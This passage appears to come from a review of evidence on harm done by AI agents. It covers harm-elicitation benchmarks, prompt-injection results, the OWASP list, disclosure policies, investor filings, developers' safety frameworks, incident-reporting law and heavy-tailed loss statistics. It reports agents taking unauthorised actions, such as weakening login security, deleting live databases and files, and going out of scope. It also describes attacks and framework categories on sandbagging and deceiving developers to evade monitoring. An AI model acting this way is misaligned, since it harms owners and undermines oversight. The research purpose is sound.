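In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for harmless requests that lead agents to cause harm. Their system, AutoElicit, rewords an ordinary request, runs an agent on it, and tries another wording if nothing harmful happens, up to ten times. Other models check that each version still sounds like something a well-meaning user would ask. In one case, the user wanted an account with limited access, and the agent weakened the login security of the whole computer.

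AutoElicit leaves out a simple kind of accident, such as when an agent understands that the user wants to keep a file but clicks "Delete" instead of "Save". Jones and colleagues treat this as a general mistake that better models will probably stop making. They look only for harmful steps that an agent takes deliberately after misreading the request. The user loses the file either way, so a full test of accidents would need to include both kinds.

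*Overeager Coding Agents*, the source of the earlier example about a deleted settings file, reports about 7,500 runs of coding agents across 500 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent can take actions that the user has not authorised, such as deleting a backup or reading stored passwords, and fixed rules detect whether it does. A person who rechecked 50 runs agreed with about three-quarters of the failures that the rules had flagged, and all the false alarms came from one type of scenario.

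*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and broadest test of everyday work. It has 100 tasks derived from more than 10 million requests that people made to personal assistants. The agent might have to choose a restaurant or arrange a clinic appointment using a typical user's messy files. In the clinic task, it must use a private calendar entry to find a suitable time without mentioning the entry in its reply. In November 2026, Koc and colleagues tested twelve models in a total of 53,100 runs.

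### What the failure rates mean

The rates from these tests differ enormously, partly because they are shares of different things.

| Test | Failure rate | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu | 24% for the safest agent | Failures with imitation tools |
| OpenAgentSafety | 50% to 86% | Unsafe behaviour after harmless requests, in tasks that expose a safety weakness |
| BLIND-ACT | 41% on average | Tasks in which the agent completed the undesired action |
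| AutoElicit | 58% to 87% | Starting requests for which some rewording led to harm |
| *Overeager Coding Agents* | 0.2% to 28% | Runs with an unauthorised action |
| ShellBench | 9% to 24% | Runs that broke at least one safety criterion |

The AutoElicit rates are the weakest evidence about ordinary use. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Operator, an OpenAI agent, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five attempts with the original wording. They then reworded those tasks until something went wrong, which produced the high rates. People who checked a sample of the runs labelled harmful also rejected about one in five. The test shows that a small change in a reasonable request can lead to serious harm, even with strong models. On 30 of the most dangerous starting requests in each of two groups, Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm in 80% and 70% of cases, according to the automatic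 judge and a preliminary human check.

*SNARE* (2026), a later test of overeager coding agents, also searched for failures. Its software directed more runs to the scenarios that most often caused trouble, and 19.5% of 10,000 runs went out of scope, compared with an average of 10.8% in *Overeager Coding Agents*, which used a fixed set of tasks. The two tests did not use the same agents and models, so the search may not explain the whole difference.

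ShellBench should be closer to everyday use because its tasks come from real requests. GPT-6 Astra broke a safety criterion in 9.4% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 12.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 24.4%. Of the runs that met every correctness requirement, one in ten still broke a safety criterion.

Some of these failures would do little or no harm. On one task, 80% of runs failed to include a plan to cover a child's school pickup. An answer that never mentioned the pickup also failed, though it was arguably just incomplete. On a freight task, 40% of runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, which could cost the user money if nobody noticed. ShellBench gives both failures the same weight.

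A language model also did most of the grading. In a sample, people confirmed 81 of its 84 passes on safety criteria but only 10 of its 17 failures. The model passed 94% of safety criteria overall, so its mistaken passes and failures would roughly cancel out, and the overall rate may be about right even though many individual verdicts are wrong. Some of the workspaces also contain phishing emails, so not every failure is an accident.

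The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, a product that stops to ask before continuing. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, was in between at 5.4%. But Koc and colleagues found that the failure rate, averaged over eleven models, was only three percentage points higher in Claude Code than in Codex. The five products they tested didn't include OpenHands, and their tasks tested answer quality more than restraint in using a command line.

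The wording of a test can also hide accidents. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 took no unauthorised actions on 76 scenarios when the request stated what it was allowed to do. The rate rose to 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. Users rarely write such statements, so a benchmark that includes them will make agents look safer than they are. The effect was only 2.6 percentage points in the larger set of scenarios, where other features of the request also varied.

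*SEAM* therefore compares how the same agent acts when the user states a risk with how it acts when it has to infer the risk from two facts that are harmless on their own, such as an allergy in one document and an ingredient in another. It does not compare rates of harmful actions across benchmarks.

Developers' own tests have also uncovered accidents, as Wang and colleagues' catalogue showed, but these examples don't give a failure rate. Developers publish documents about new models, called model cards. Jones and colleagues describe the evidence in these cards as anecdotal, citing two from OpenAI. *Overeager Coding Agents* notes that Anthropic's published test of Claude Code's permission system covers only one agent and a closed set of cases. A buyer therefore can't use such tests to compare how often rival products damage files during ordinary work.

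### Harm to the agent's owner

Zhang and Jiang (2026) argue in *Owner-Harm* that benchmarks concentrate on crimes against third parties and neglect harm to the organisation that deploys the agent. They list eight kinds of such harm, including leaked passwords, deleted files and actions taken without the required approval. Their main evidence comes from testing Nous, a filter they built to block dangerous actions. It caught all 176 harmful scenarios from AgentHarm but only 4 of 27 prompt injection tasks from AgentDojo, which mostly hurt the agent's owner.

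Zhang and Jiang's control experiment undermines the idea that harm to owners is harder to detect. A general language model without special rules caught 63% of the AgentHarm scenarios and 59% of the AgentDojo tasks. The Nous filter did badly on AgentDojo because its rules were written to catch the kinds of commands used in AgentHarm, while AgentDojo's attackers use ordinary tools for sending money or email. Zhang and Jiang accept this explanation. Their headline result therefore reflects the rules in one filter more than a gap in benchmarks.

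The paper's comparison with AgentHarm, AgentDojo, ToolEmu and a list of risks from OWASP also shows a smaller gap in earlier work than the paper suggests. It rates ToolEmu as fully covering leaked passwords, exposed private data, destroyed assets and unauthorised actions. The only kind of harm missing from all four is the betrayal of commercially sensitive relationships. The paper's example is Samsung employees who pasted source code into ChatGPT, which is a mistake by people and not by an agent.

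Harm to owners is also different from accidental harm. Two of the three incidents that open the argument are attacks that researchers demonstrated on Slack's AI assistant and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The third, an unauthorised post by an agent at Meta, involved no attacker. A benchmark could cover all eight kinds of harm using only prompt injection attacks.

Zhang and Jiang are more convincing about what information an agent needs. An agent can't tell a payment to a supplier from a payment to a thief unless it knows whom the company meant to pay. They recommend that benchmarks state which resources belong to the owner, whom the owner trusts and what the agent may do. This information could also help prevent accidents, for example if a coding agent knows that internal screenshots must not leave the company. But the experiment with Claude Code's permitted actions suggests that a benchmark that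 includes this information would be easier than most real work.

### The case for attack benchmarks

Designers of attack benchmarks have a good reason not to follow the incident record closely. Attackers look for methods that defenders haven't tested, so a benchmark limited to past attacks would always be out of date. Attackers can also try repeatedly, so an attack with a low success rate on a benchmark can still be dangerous. If an attack works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

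Harmful injections may also be rare because researchers tested for them early. GPT-4 followed the injected instruction in 24% of InjecAgent's cases, and in 47% when the attacker used stronger wording. Li and colleagues tested twelve newer models on 50 of the stronger cases, and ten of the models never followed the instruction. Grok 4.20 followed it once, and Llama 4 Maverick followed it in 42% of cases. Developers who knew about the problem had two years to train against it, and most seem to have succeeded on this test.

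It is less clear that models have solved the general problem. InjecAgent's cases are public and fixed, so models may have learned to recognise that style of attack. In AgentLAB, a newer benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded about 70% of the time.

*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) places attacks inside ordinary food delivery, shopping and travel tasks. In one task, an agent had information about the user's allergy, but false product details misled it into ordering something unsafe. Attacks succeeded in an average of 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the model. These averages include attackers who could change the agent's memory or basic instructions, which is far more access than most outsiders have. When attackers could only alter what the agent saw in its environment, such as product descriptions, they succeeded in 16% of shopping tasks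 against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14% against Gemini 3 Flash.

Low success rates for prompt injection may therefore justify more testing for accidents, but not an end to testing for attacks. The five models in Wang and colleagues' replications did worse without an attacker than against prompt injection. This would be expected if developers had trained against attacks, which benchmarks measured, and given less attention to accidents. The replications can't confirm that explanation, because the accidents may have been harder to avoid. A developer could test it by training a model on some accident scenarios and then measuring whether it does less damage in new ones.

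## How threat lists, company policies and safety frameworks compare with recorded incidents

Besides benchmarks, several kinds of document influence which dangers receive attention. Security teams consult ranked lists of risks, vendors publish rules about which flaws outsiders may report, publicly traded companies warn investors about what could go wrong, and the largest AI developers have frameworks for the dangers they consider most serious. Several of these documents concentrate on attackers, but more often they leave out everyday accidents because the harm is too small or because a mistake made during ordinary work isn't a flaw that someone can report and fix.

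### The OWASP list for language model applications

OWASP ranks misconfiguration second among web application risks, and it publishes a separate top ten for software built on large language models. Security teams use this list to decide which risks get a safeguard, a test or an audit. The 2026 edition, published in August, ranks prompt injection first and the disclosure of sensitive information second. "Excessive agency" is third, up from sixth in the previous edition. OWASP uses the term for an application with more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, and it is the entry closest to accidents like the deletion of SaaStr's database.

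Expert votes carry three-quarters of the weight in ordering the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, and a ranking based on incident records carries the other quarter. About 29 practitioners voted by scoring 20 candidate risks by importance. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, describe how they built the incident-based ranking and how well it matches the votes. Both help to lead the OWASP project, so they were testing their own list, although their analysis is not an official OWASP publication.

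They collected 7,714 records and labelled 6,639 of them. Three language models read each record and assigned it to one of the 20 risks, and a person checked samples to estimate how often the labels were wrong. The labels were right 93% of the time for prompt injection but only 13% of the time for weaknesses in the specialised databases that language models search. A statistical model then adjusted the count for each risk to account for these errors.

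The two rankings agree only weakly. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval includes zero, so the experts' ranking may match the ranking from the records no better than chance. The table shows the five largest differences.

| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
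| Planting false records in an agent's memory | 4 | 16 |
| Exploiting the interface between a model and its tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Using a language model as a weapon | 17 | 8 |

The three risks that rank much higher among experts than in the incident records are all attacks on AI systems. Experts may be exaggerating such attacks, but the incident ranks are very uncertain. Prompt injection could plausibly rank anywhere from 4th to 18th.

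A bigger problem is that 6,297 of the 6,639 labelled records (95%) come from databases of software flaws and patches, and only 342 are reports of harm. A software advisory warns users about a flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it. An agent that deletes the wrong folder while working as designed would rarely lead to an advisory. The comparison therefore can't show whether attackers or accidents do more damage, and a low rank in it doesn't mean that a risk rarely causes harm.

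Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low because developers' defenses stop most attacks. This doesn't fit the data well, because an advisory can be issued without a successful attack. Prompt injection may instead be rare in these databases because advisories usually describe a flaw in one product, while prompt injection is a weakness of language models in general. The explanation for the two attacks on memory and tools, that they are too new to have left much of a record, is more convincing.

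The labels are also doubtful. The models labelled 863 incidents as the use of a language model as a weapon. Lambros and Wilson attribute that number to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and disinformation. But the whole collection contains only 342 reports of harm, so at least 521 of the 863 must be software advisories, which suggests that the models mislabelled many of them. About 38% of the 1,200 records that a person checked belonged to none of the 20 risks, yet the classifier behind the ranking always assigned one. When Lambros and Wilson tested their method on a separate OWASP collection of 46 incidents about agents, it reproduced only 26% of the existing labels.

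Lambros and Wilson still call the expert ranking robust, because four other language models did not produce a more accurate order of incidents. That result supports the choice of classifier but is little evidence about the experts, whose votes would have been the same whichever model had labelled the records. They also tested the models against 1,200 judgements all made by one person, which they acknowledge is their main limitation.

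### Flaws that vendors ask outsiders to report

Many software companies publish a disclosure policy, which explains how outsiders can report a security flaw, and some pay for useful reports through a bug bounty programme. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 40% offered rewards and 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies.

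The study then compared the policies with incidents from the AI Incident Database and with academic research. To classify the research, it developed categories from 146 articles and applied them to 359 papers from four security conferences.

| Source | Material | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' policies | 140 mentions of AI-related flaws | Usually accept reports about data access, permissions, stolen models and prompt injection; usually reject false answers and bypassed safeguards |
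| Recorded incidents | 320 incidents up to December 2024 | Discrimination and toxic content 26%, system failures 25%, misinformation 15%, loss of privacy 11% |
| Research | 359 papers from 2020 to 2024 | Over half on misleading inputs, corrupted training data and the extraction of models |

The policies and papers mostly cover technical attacks, while the incidents mostly concern what AI systems say and how they fail. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, for example, give considerable attention to model theft and misleading inputs, each of which accounts for less than 10% of the incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation make up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports of these problems.

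Part of this mismatch is reasonable. A bounty programme pays people to find flaws that engineers can fix, and OpenAI argues in its policy that problems with a model's answers are not flaws of that kind. The incident data also reflect what the press chose to cover, and they end in 2024, so they miss most of the agent accidents in the newer catalogues.

The policies help prevent some kinds of carelessness more than others. All nine that mentioned access to other people's data accepted reports about it, and all eight that mentioned permissions accepted reports about those. These policies define a flaw by its result, so a researcher who found a customer database open to the internet could probably report it under them, even if no attacker had accessed it.

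An agent's one-off mistake would be harder to report. Google rejects reports of bypassed safeguards partly because a bypass affects only the user's own session, and the same could be said of an agent that deletes its own user's files. Meta excludes problems that people can't reproduce consistently. That might rule out mistakes like the unapproved wiki edits in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which occurred in 12 of 30 runs.

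Vendors have also tended to change their policies after problems were known. Researchers published a model extraction attack in 2016, but the first vendors to accept reports of such attacks, Google and Microsoft, did so only in 2023. Piao and colleagues caution that some companies may have accepted AI-related reports under general rules long before their policies mentioned AI. The company behind the code editor Cursor, for instance, has fixed prompt injection flaws although its policy doesn't mention them.

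### Warnings to investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. *Whose Risks Count?* tests whether companies had warned about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused.

The researchers started with 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They kept the 1,901 incidents for which a company responsible for the AI system had filed reports both before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and passages from the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and the researchers looked for matches.

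| Was the type of risk in the company's filings? | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only afterwards | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only beforehand | 7 (0.4%) |
| Neither | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies most often leave out harms to society as a whole. Disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information and the concentration of power were missing from the filings in 98% of cases, compared with 33% for "system failures". The researchers conclude that filings cover harm that could cost the company money and tend to omit harm that falls on the public.

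The "system failures" category combines attacks on AI systems with false answers and unreliable performance, so we can't tell from the 33% whether companies warn more about attackers than about mistakes. The detailed results give no sign that they do. Security flaws and attacks, unreliable performance, and fraud are all among the risks that companies failed to mention in 30% to 42% of cases. The range was 55% to 64% for privacy violations, a category that would include many accidental exposures but also contains deliberate misuse of data.

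Selection strongly affects these results too. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, largely because many reports of fraud don't name the company whose AI system the criminals used. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they had no SEC filings to compare. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, and Meta before 41%.

A company's warning can match recorded incidents without much detail. Alphabet's general sentence about AI causing "harmful content, inaccuracies" can cover many separate incidents. In January 2026, Meta warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", a phrase that includes both attacks and accidents. Three months later, hackers began using Meta's support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts. Meta revised the warning in its next filing but did not mention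 the takeovers.

Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Much of the reason is probably that few single incidents are material to the finances of a company as large as Alphabet. An agent that deletes one customer's records can seriously harm that customer without being material to the company that made it. But warnings have quickly come to cover more of the general types of risk. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

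### The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The companies that train the most capable models, often called frontier developers, publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April.

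| Developer | Risk category | Does it assume a malicious person? | Does it concern the model's own conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | New types of chemical and biological weapons | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Misaligned systems in important roles | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Automated research | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | No |
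| OpenAI | Cyberattacks | Yes | Partly |
| OpenAI | AI that improves AI | No | Partly |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Cyberattacks | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Misalignment and machine-learning research | Partly | Yes |

Seven of the eleven categories involve someone who wants to do harm. The other four at least partly cover what a model might do by itself or how fast AI could advance. None of the eleven covers careless deployment, such as giving an agent too many permissions or connecting a test suite to a live database.

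Some categories cover harm that nobody intended. Anthropic's third category concerns systems that could "either deliberately or inadvertently" carry out sabotage, for example by altering how a company trains its next model. But the category applies only if the sabotage makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. The loss of SaaStr's 1,206 records falls far short of that threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the latest version merges misalignment and machine-learning research, which Google DeepMind used to treat separately.

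OpenAI also studies five "research categories" of risk that don't yet meet its criteria for full tracking: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. The first four concern the model's own conduct. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says that of the fully tracked categories, only cyberattacks trigger safeguards against misalignment.

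All three developers give severity as the reason for their selection. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk by examples such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says that other policies deal with lesser harms. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the new definitions in Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision were meant to separate routine operational concerns from the most consequential threats.

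OpenAI's safety framework leaves out ordinary accidents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to qualify. An agent that wipes a company's only copy of its accounts meets most of these conditions, since the loss is immediate and measurable, but it isn't severe enough. An attack that wiped the same files would be left out for the same reason, so the frameworks don't give small attacks priority over small accidents.

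The developers' security plans do mention careless settings, but as a weakness that attackers could use. A 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) includes regular audits of the company's cloud systems to reduce the "risk of compromise due to cloud misconfiguration". These audits are meant to protect Anthropic's own models and secrets, so they don't help a customer that gives Claude the password to a live database.

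Some planned safeguards could also catch accidents. To prepare for automated research, Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development work inside the company and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. Such a search might also reveal that an agent had deleted the wrong files. But most of the accidents in the catalogues happened at other companies, which would need their own logs.

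A framework aimed at malicious use can also lead to accidents. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks requires tests of hacking ability, and the Hugging Face intrusion began with such a test. None of the eleven categories specifically covers keeping these tests contained, though general safeguards for a model's conduct may help.

### Incident reports under California and EU law

Developers' frameworks have influenced legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, among other laws. Developers have since written new documents to comply with those laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's requirements and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 includes cyber offence, which isn't one of the four categories in its own policy.

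SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) notes. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

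- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

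A catastrophic risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be a crime such as theft if a person did it. The last two don't require a malicious person. An agent that broke into a bank during a badly contained test could qualify if the damage was large enough.

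The EU's definition of a serious incident has a lower threshold. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. It includes malfunctions and applies regardless of intent. But the reporting duty in Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing. Coding agents and office assistants don't normally count as high-risk. Providers usually have 15 days to report, but only ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

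The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, many of them until December 2027 at the latest. A delay would leave the reporting duty with little practical effect until then. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

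The table applies SB 53 and Article 73 to three real cases and an invented one.

| Incident | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under Article 73? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents publish 13,000 internal screenshots | No, because there were no injuries and no known loss near $1 billion | Probably not, because a coding agent isn't normally high-risk |
| Replit's agent deletes SaaStr's live database | No, for the same reason | Probably not, for the same reason |
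| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Probably not, because the known damage was far too small | Probably not, because models under test aren't high-risk products on the market |
| A hiring system sends applicants' files to the wrong employer | No | Possibly, as a breach of duties that protect personal data |

The two laws exclude these accidents for different reasons. California's threshold for harm is so high that most attacks would fall below it too. The EU law covers much smaller harms, but only from certain kinds of system. The Hugging Face intrusion might still come under the separate EU duty for general-purpose models if regulators considered the harm serious. It could also fall under SB 53's fourth category if the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its monitoring and there was evidence of a greater catastrophic risk.

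Even incidents that developers report may add little to the public record. *Whose Risks Count?* points out that under the EU's rules, reports about high-risk systems go to the authorities and not to the public. California exempts its reports from public records requests, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

Both laws also place these duties on the developer or provider of the AI system. A travel company whose programmers use a coding agent is neither, so the laws don't require it to tell anyone if the agent publishes the company's screenshots. Breach notification law might require the company to notify a regulator if the screenshots show customers' personal data, but not if they show only an unreleased product.

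## Whether protective effort should follow past harm

The records and the emphasis of current safety work together suggest an argument that attackers get too much attention. It has three premises:

1. Most of the recorded harm done by AI agents is accidental.
2. Protective effort should go where harm has occurred.
3. Most effort now goes to stopping attackers.

The claim that most harm is accidental rests on counts such as that of Wang and colleagues, who found no attacker in 62 of 72 real-world incidents. The claim is weaker if harm is measured by damage instead of by the number of incidents. The claim about current effort fits many benchmarks and seven of the eleven categories in the largest developers' frameworks, although counting categories doesn't measure spending. Even if both claims are right, the conclusion follows only if effort should match past harm, which is the most doubtful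 part of the argument.

Researchers differ on where protective effort should go next. Wang and colleagues point out that defences against prompt injection look for planted instructions, which accidents don't contain, and they advise builders to prevent agents from accessing the credentials for live systems. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) concentrate on attackers. They want security teams to build a knowledge base of the traces that attacks on AI systems leave, and they warn that many such attacks go unreported.

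### Harm prevented per unit of effort

A company with a limited budget needs to know how much harm each possible measure would prevent, which can differ greatly from how much harm each cause does:

Harm prevented per unit of effort = (expected harm without the measure − expected harm with it) ÷ cost of the measure

Expected harm is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. A cause that does great harm may still be a poor target for protective effort if no affordable measure reduces it.

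Suppose that a group of companies has the following losses in a typical year, plus a small chance of a disastrous attack.

| Source of loss | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 60 × $50,000 | $3 million |
| Ordinary attacks | 10 × $1 million | $10 million |
| Rare attack | 1% × $10 billion | $100 million |

Leaving out the rare attack, accidents make up 86% of the incidents but only 23% of the losses. Spending based on the number of incidents would go mostly to accidents, while spending based on losses would go mostly to attacks. Either could be the wrong split, because neither takes into account how much loss the money would prevent. If the same money could either halve the accidents, saving $1.5 million, or cut attack losses by a tenth, saving $1 million, accidents would be the better target even though attacks do over three times as much damage.

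Including the rare attack reverses the result, because a tenth of $110 million is $11 million. The two options are equally good when the yearly chance of the rare attack is 1 in 2,000. No company has records long enough to tell whether the true chance is higher or lower.

The $11 million figure also depends on the measure reducing the risk of the rare attack as much as it reduces ordinary losses. A better phishing filter might prevent a tenth of ordinary losses but do nothing against a foreign intelligence service, and would then save only $1 million.

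Costs matter as much as savings. Wang and colleagues built their replications for $3.28 each, and rerunning them on a new model is also cheap. That price presumably excludes the researchers' time, but looking for accidents before a release still seems worth the cost, even if most of them would be minor. If a measure works against both accidents and attacks, as restricting an agent's credentials does, both savings should be counted. In the example, halving accidents and cutting all attack losses by a tenth would save $12.5 million.

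### Rare, very large losses

The most serious objection to basing protective effort on past harm is that a few very large losses can outweigh many small ones, and a short record may not include any of the large ones. Research on data breaches supports this objection.

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 losses of personal data between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States. For breaches of more than about 70,000 records, they found that:

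Pr(records lost ≥ V) ∝ 1 / V^b, with b = 0.7 ± 0.1

With b at 0.7, a breach ten times as large is only about five times as rare, so each tenfold range of breach sizes accounts for about twice as many lost records as the range below it. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when very large values are this common. If b is below 1 and breaches have no maximum size, the average size is infinite. A company can't lose more records than it holds, so the real average is finite, but it depends mostly on the largest possible breaches.

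An average from a short period is misleading in such cases. Maillart and Sornette show that the total number of lost records tends to grow in proportion to time raised to the power 1/b, or about 1.4, even if breaches become no more frequent. A period ten times as long would typically have a total about 27 times as large, and the average breach would appear almost three times as large, because a longer period has more chances to include a giant breach.

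The invented companies would have the same problem. There is a 90% chance that their ten-year record would miss the rare attack, and recorded attack losses would then average $10 million a year, when the expected loss is $110 million. If the rare attack happened once in those ten years, the average would be about $1 billion a year, about nine times the expected loss.

Attacks and accidents can differ in how much of their harm comes from a few extreme events. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, examined 1,713 American breaches from 2005 to 2017 that each exposed more than 10,000 records. Hacks exposed 7.9 billion records and accidental disclosures 1.8 billion. One hack exposed 3 billion records, 29% of the total from all causes. Hacks of more than a million records became about 19% more frequent each year, while the sizes of other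 kinds of breach stayed roughly the same.

The exponent for hacks fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015. At 0.35, a hack ten times as large is only 2.2 times as rare. Wheatley and colleagues note that Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest argued in 2016 that breaches were not becoming heavier-tailed. Some of the disagreement may arise because a trend in hacks is harder to see when they are mixed with other breaches.

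Wheatley and colleagues also forecast how many records hackers would expose in the United States in the last six months of 2018. Their mean forecast was 1.6 billion, but the median was 0.5 billion, and they gave a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. Most half-years would therefore see far fewer records exposed than the average, and a company that judged the risk from a single half-year would probably underestimate it.

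Financial losses can be heavy-tailed too. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies that put the exponent for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, low enough for an infinite mean. However, counting records overstates the cost of the largest breaches. Wheatley and colleagues report a cost of about $148 per record for breaches of up to 100,000 records, but only $1 to $5 for most breaches of more than 50 million. Assuming that the average moderate breach involves 10,000 records, they roughly estimate that moderate breaches cost the United States $42 billion a year and large ones $10 billion. Large breaches therefore need not account for most of the harm when it is measured in money.

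The most recent evidence comes from insurance claims. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 events that each harmed several organisations. Claims don't show the full economic loss, so the researchers estimated an event's size from its number of victims. An event ten times as large was five to seven times as rare, much as Maillart and Sornette had found for breaches. Henderson and colleagues then projected how often larger events would happen. The last column of the table divides each loss by the number of years.

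| Size relative to the largest event of 2020–2024 | Assumed loss | Average years between events at least this large | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | $2 billion | 4.2 | $0.5 billion |
| 10 times | $20 billion | 28 | $0.7 billion |
| 100 times | $200 billion | 206 | $1.0 billion |
| 1,000 times | $2 trillion | 906 | $2.2 billion |

If the projection is right, larger events account for more of the expected loss per year, and most of it comes from events larger than any in the data. But the projection is very uncertain. The estimate of 206 years has a standard deviation of 621 years, and two distributions with thinner tails fit the data about as well. Henderson and colleagues still find the result reassuring. They argue that insurers could handle a $200 billion loss every two centuries, because five natural disasters have each cost more than $100 billion in the past 20 years.

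Accidents can also be very large. The most expensive of the four catastrophes in the insurance data was a faulty update from CrowdStrike, at $1.7 billion, while the other three were attacks. If the invented companies also faced a 1% yearly chance of an accident that large, their expected accident losses would rise from $3 million to $20 million. Halving those losses would save $10 million, almost as much as the $11 million saved by cutting attack losses by a tenth. Heavy tails are therefore a reason to consider the worst accidents as well as the worst attacks. For data breaches, though, the American evidence suggests that hacks have the heavier tail.

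### Attackers who adapt and defences that already work

Unlike accidents, attackers respond to defences. If a company separates its test database from its live one, the hazard from that connection is gone until somebody reconnects them, but an attacker who finds one route closed may try another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that used AI to check whether security products had detected its tools, and to change the tools if they had.

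Past losses are a poor guide when attackers adapt, because attackers go wherever defences are weak. A company that moved its whole security budget to accident prevention after a year of low attack losses would probably lose more to attacks the next year. Adaptation also makes some defences less valuable. If attackers caused half of the blocked losses by other routes, a defence that blocked a tenth of ordinary attack losses would save the invented companies $500,000 a year instead of $1 million. Adaptation is therefore a good reason to keep defending against attackers, but not to buy every defence against them. Removing data that an agent doesn't need should stay effective for longer than blocking one known method of stealing it.

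Accidents don't adapt, but if each agent keeps having them at the same rate, their number grows in proportion to the number of agents deployed. Each new agent brings new permissions and new chances to act on the wrong file without anyone planning harm. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, accidents increased much faster than attacks between 2025 and 2026.

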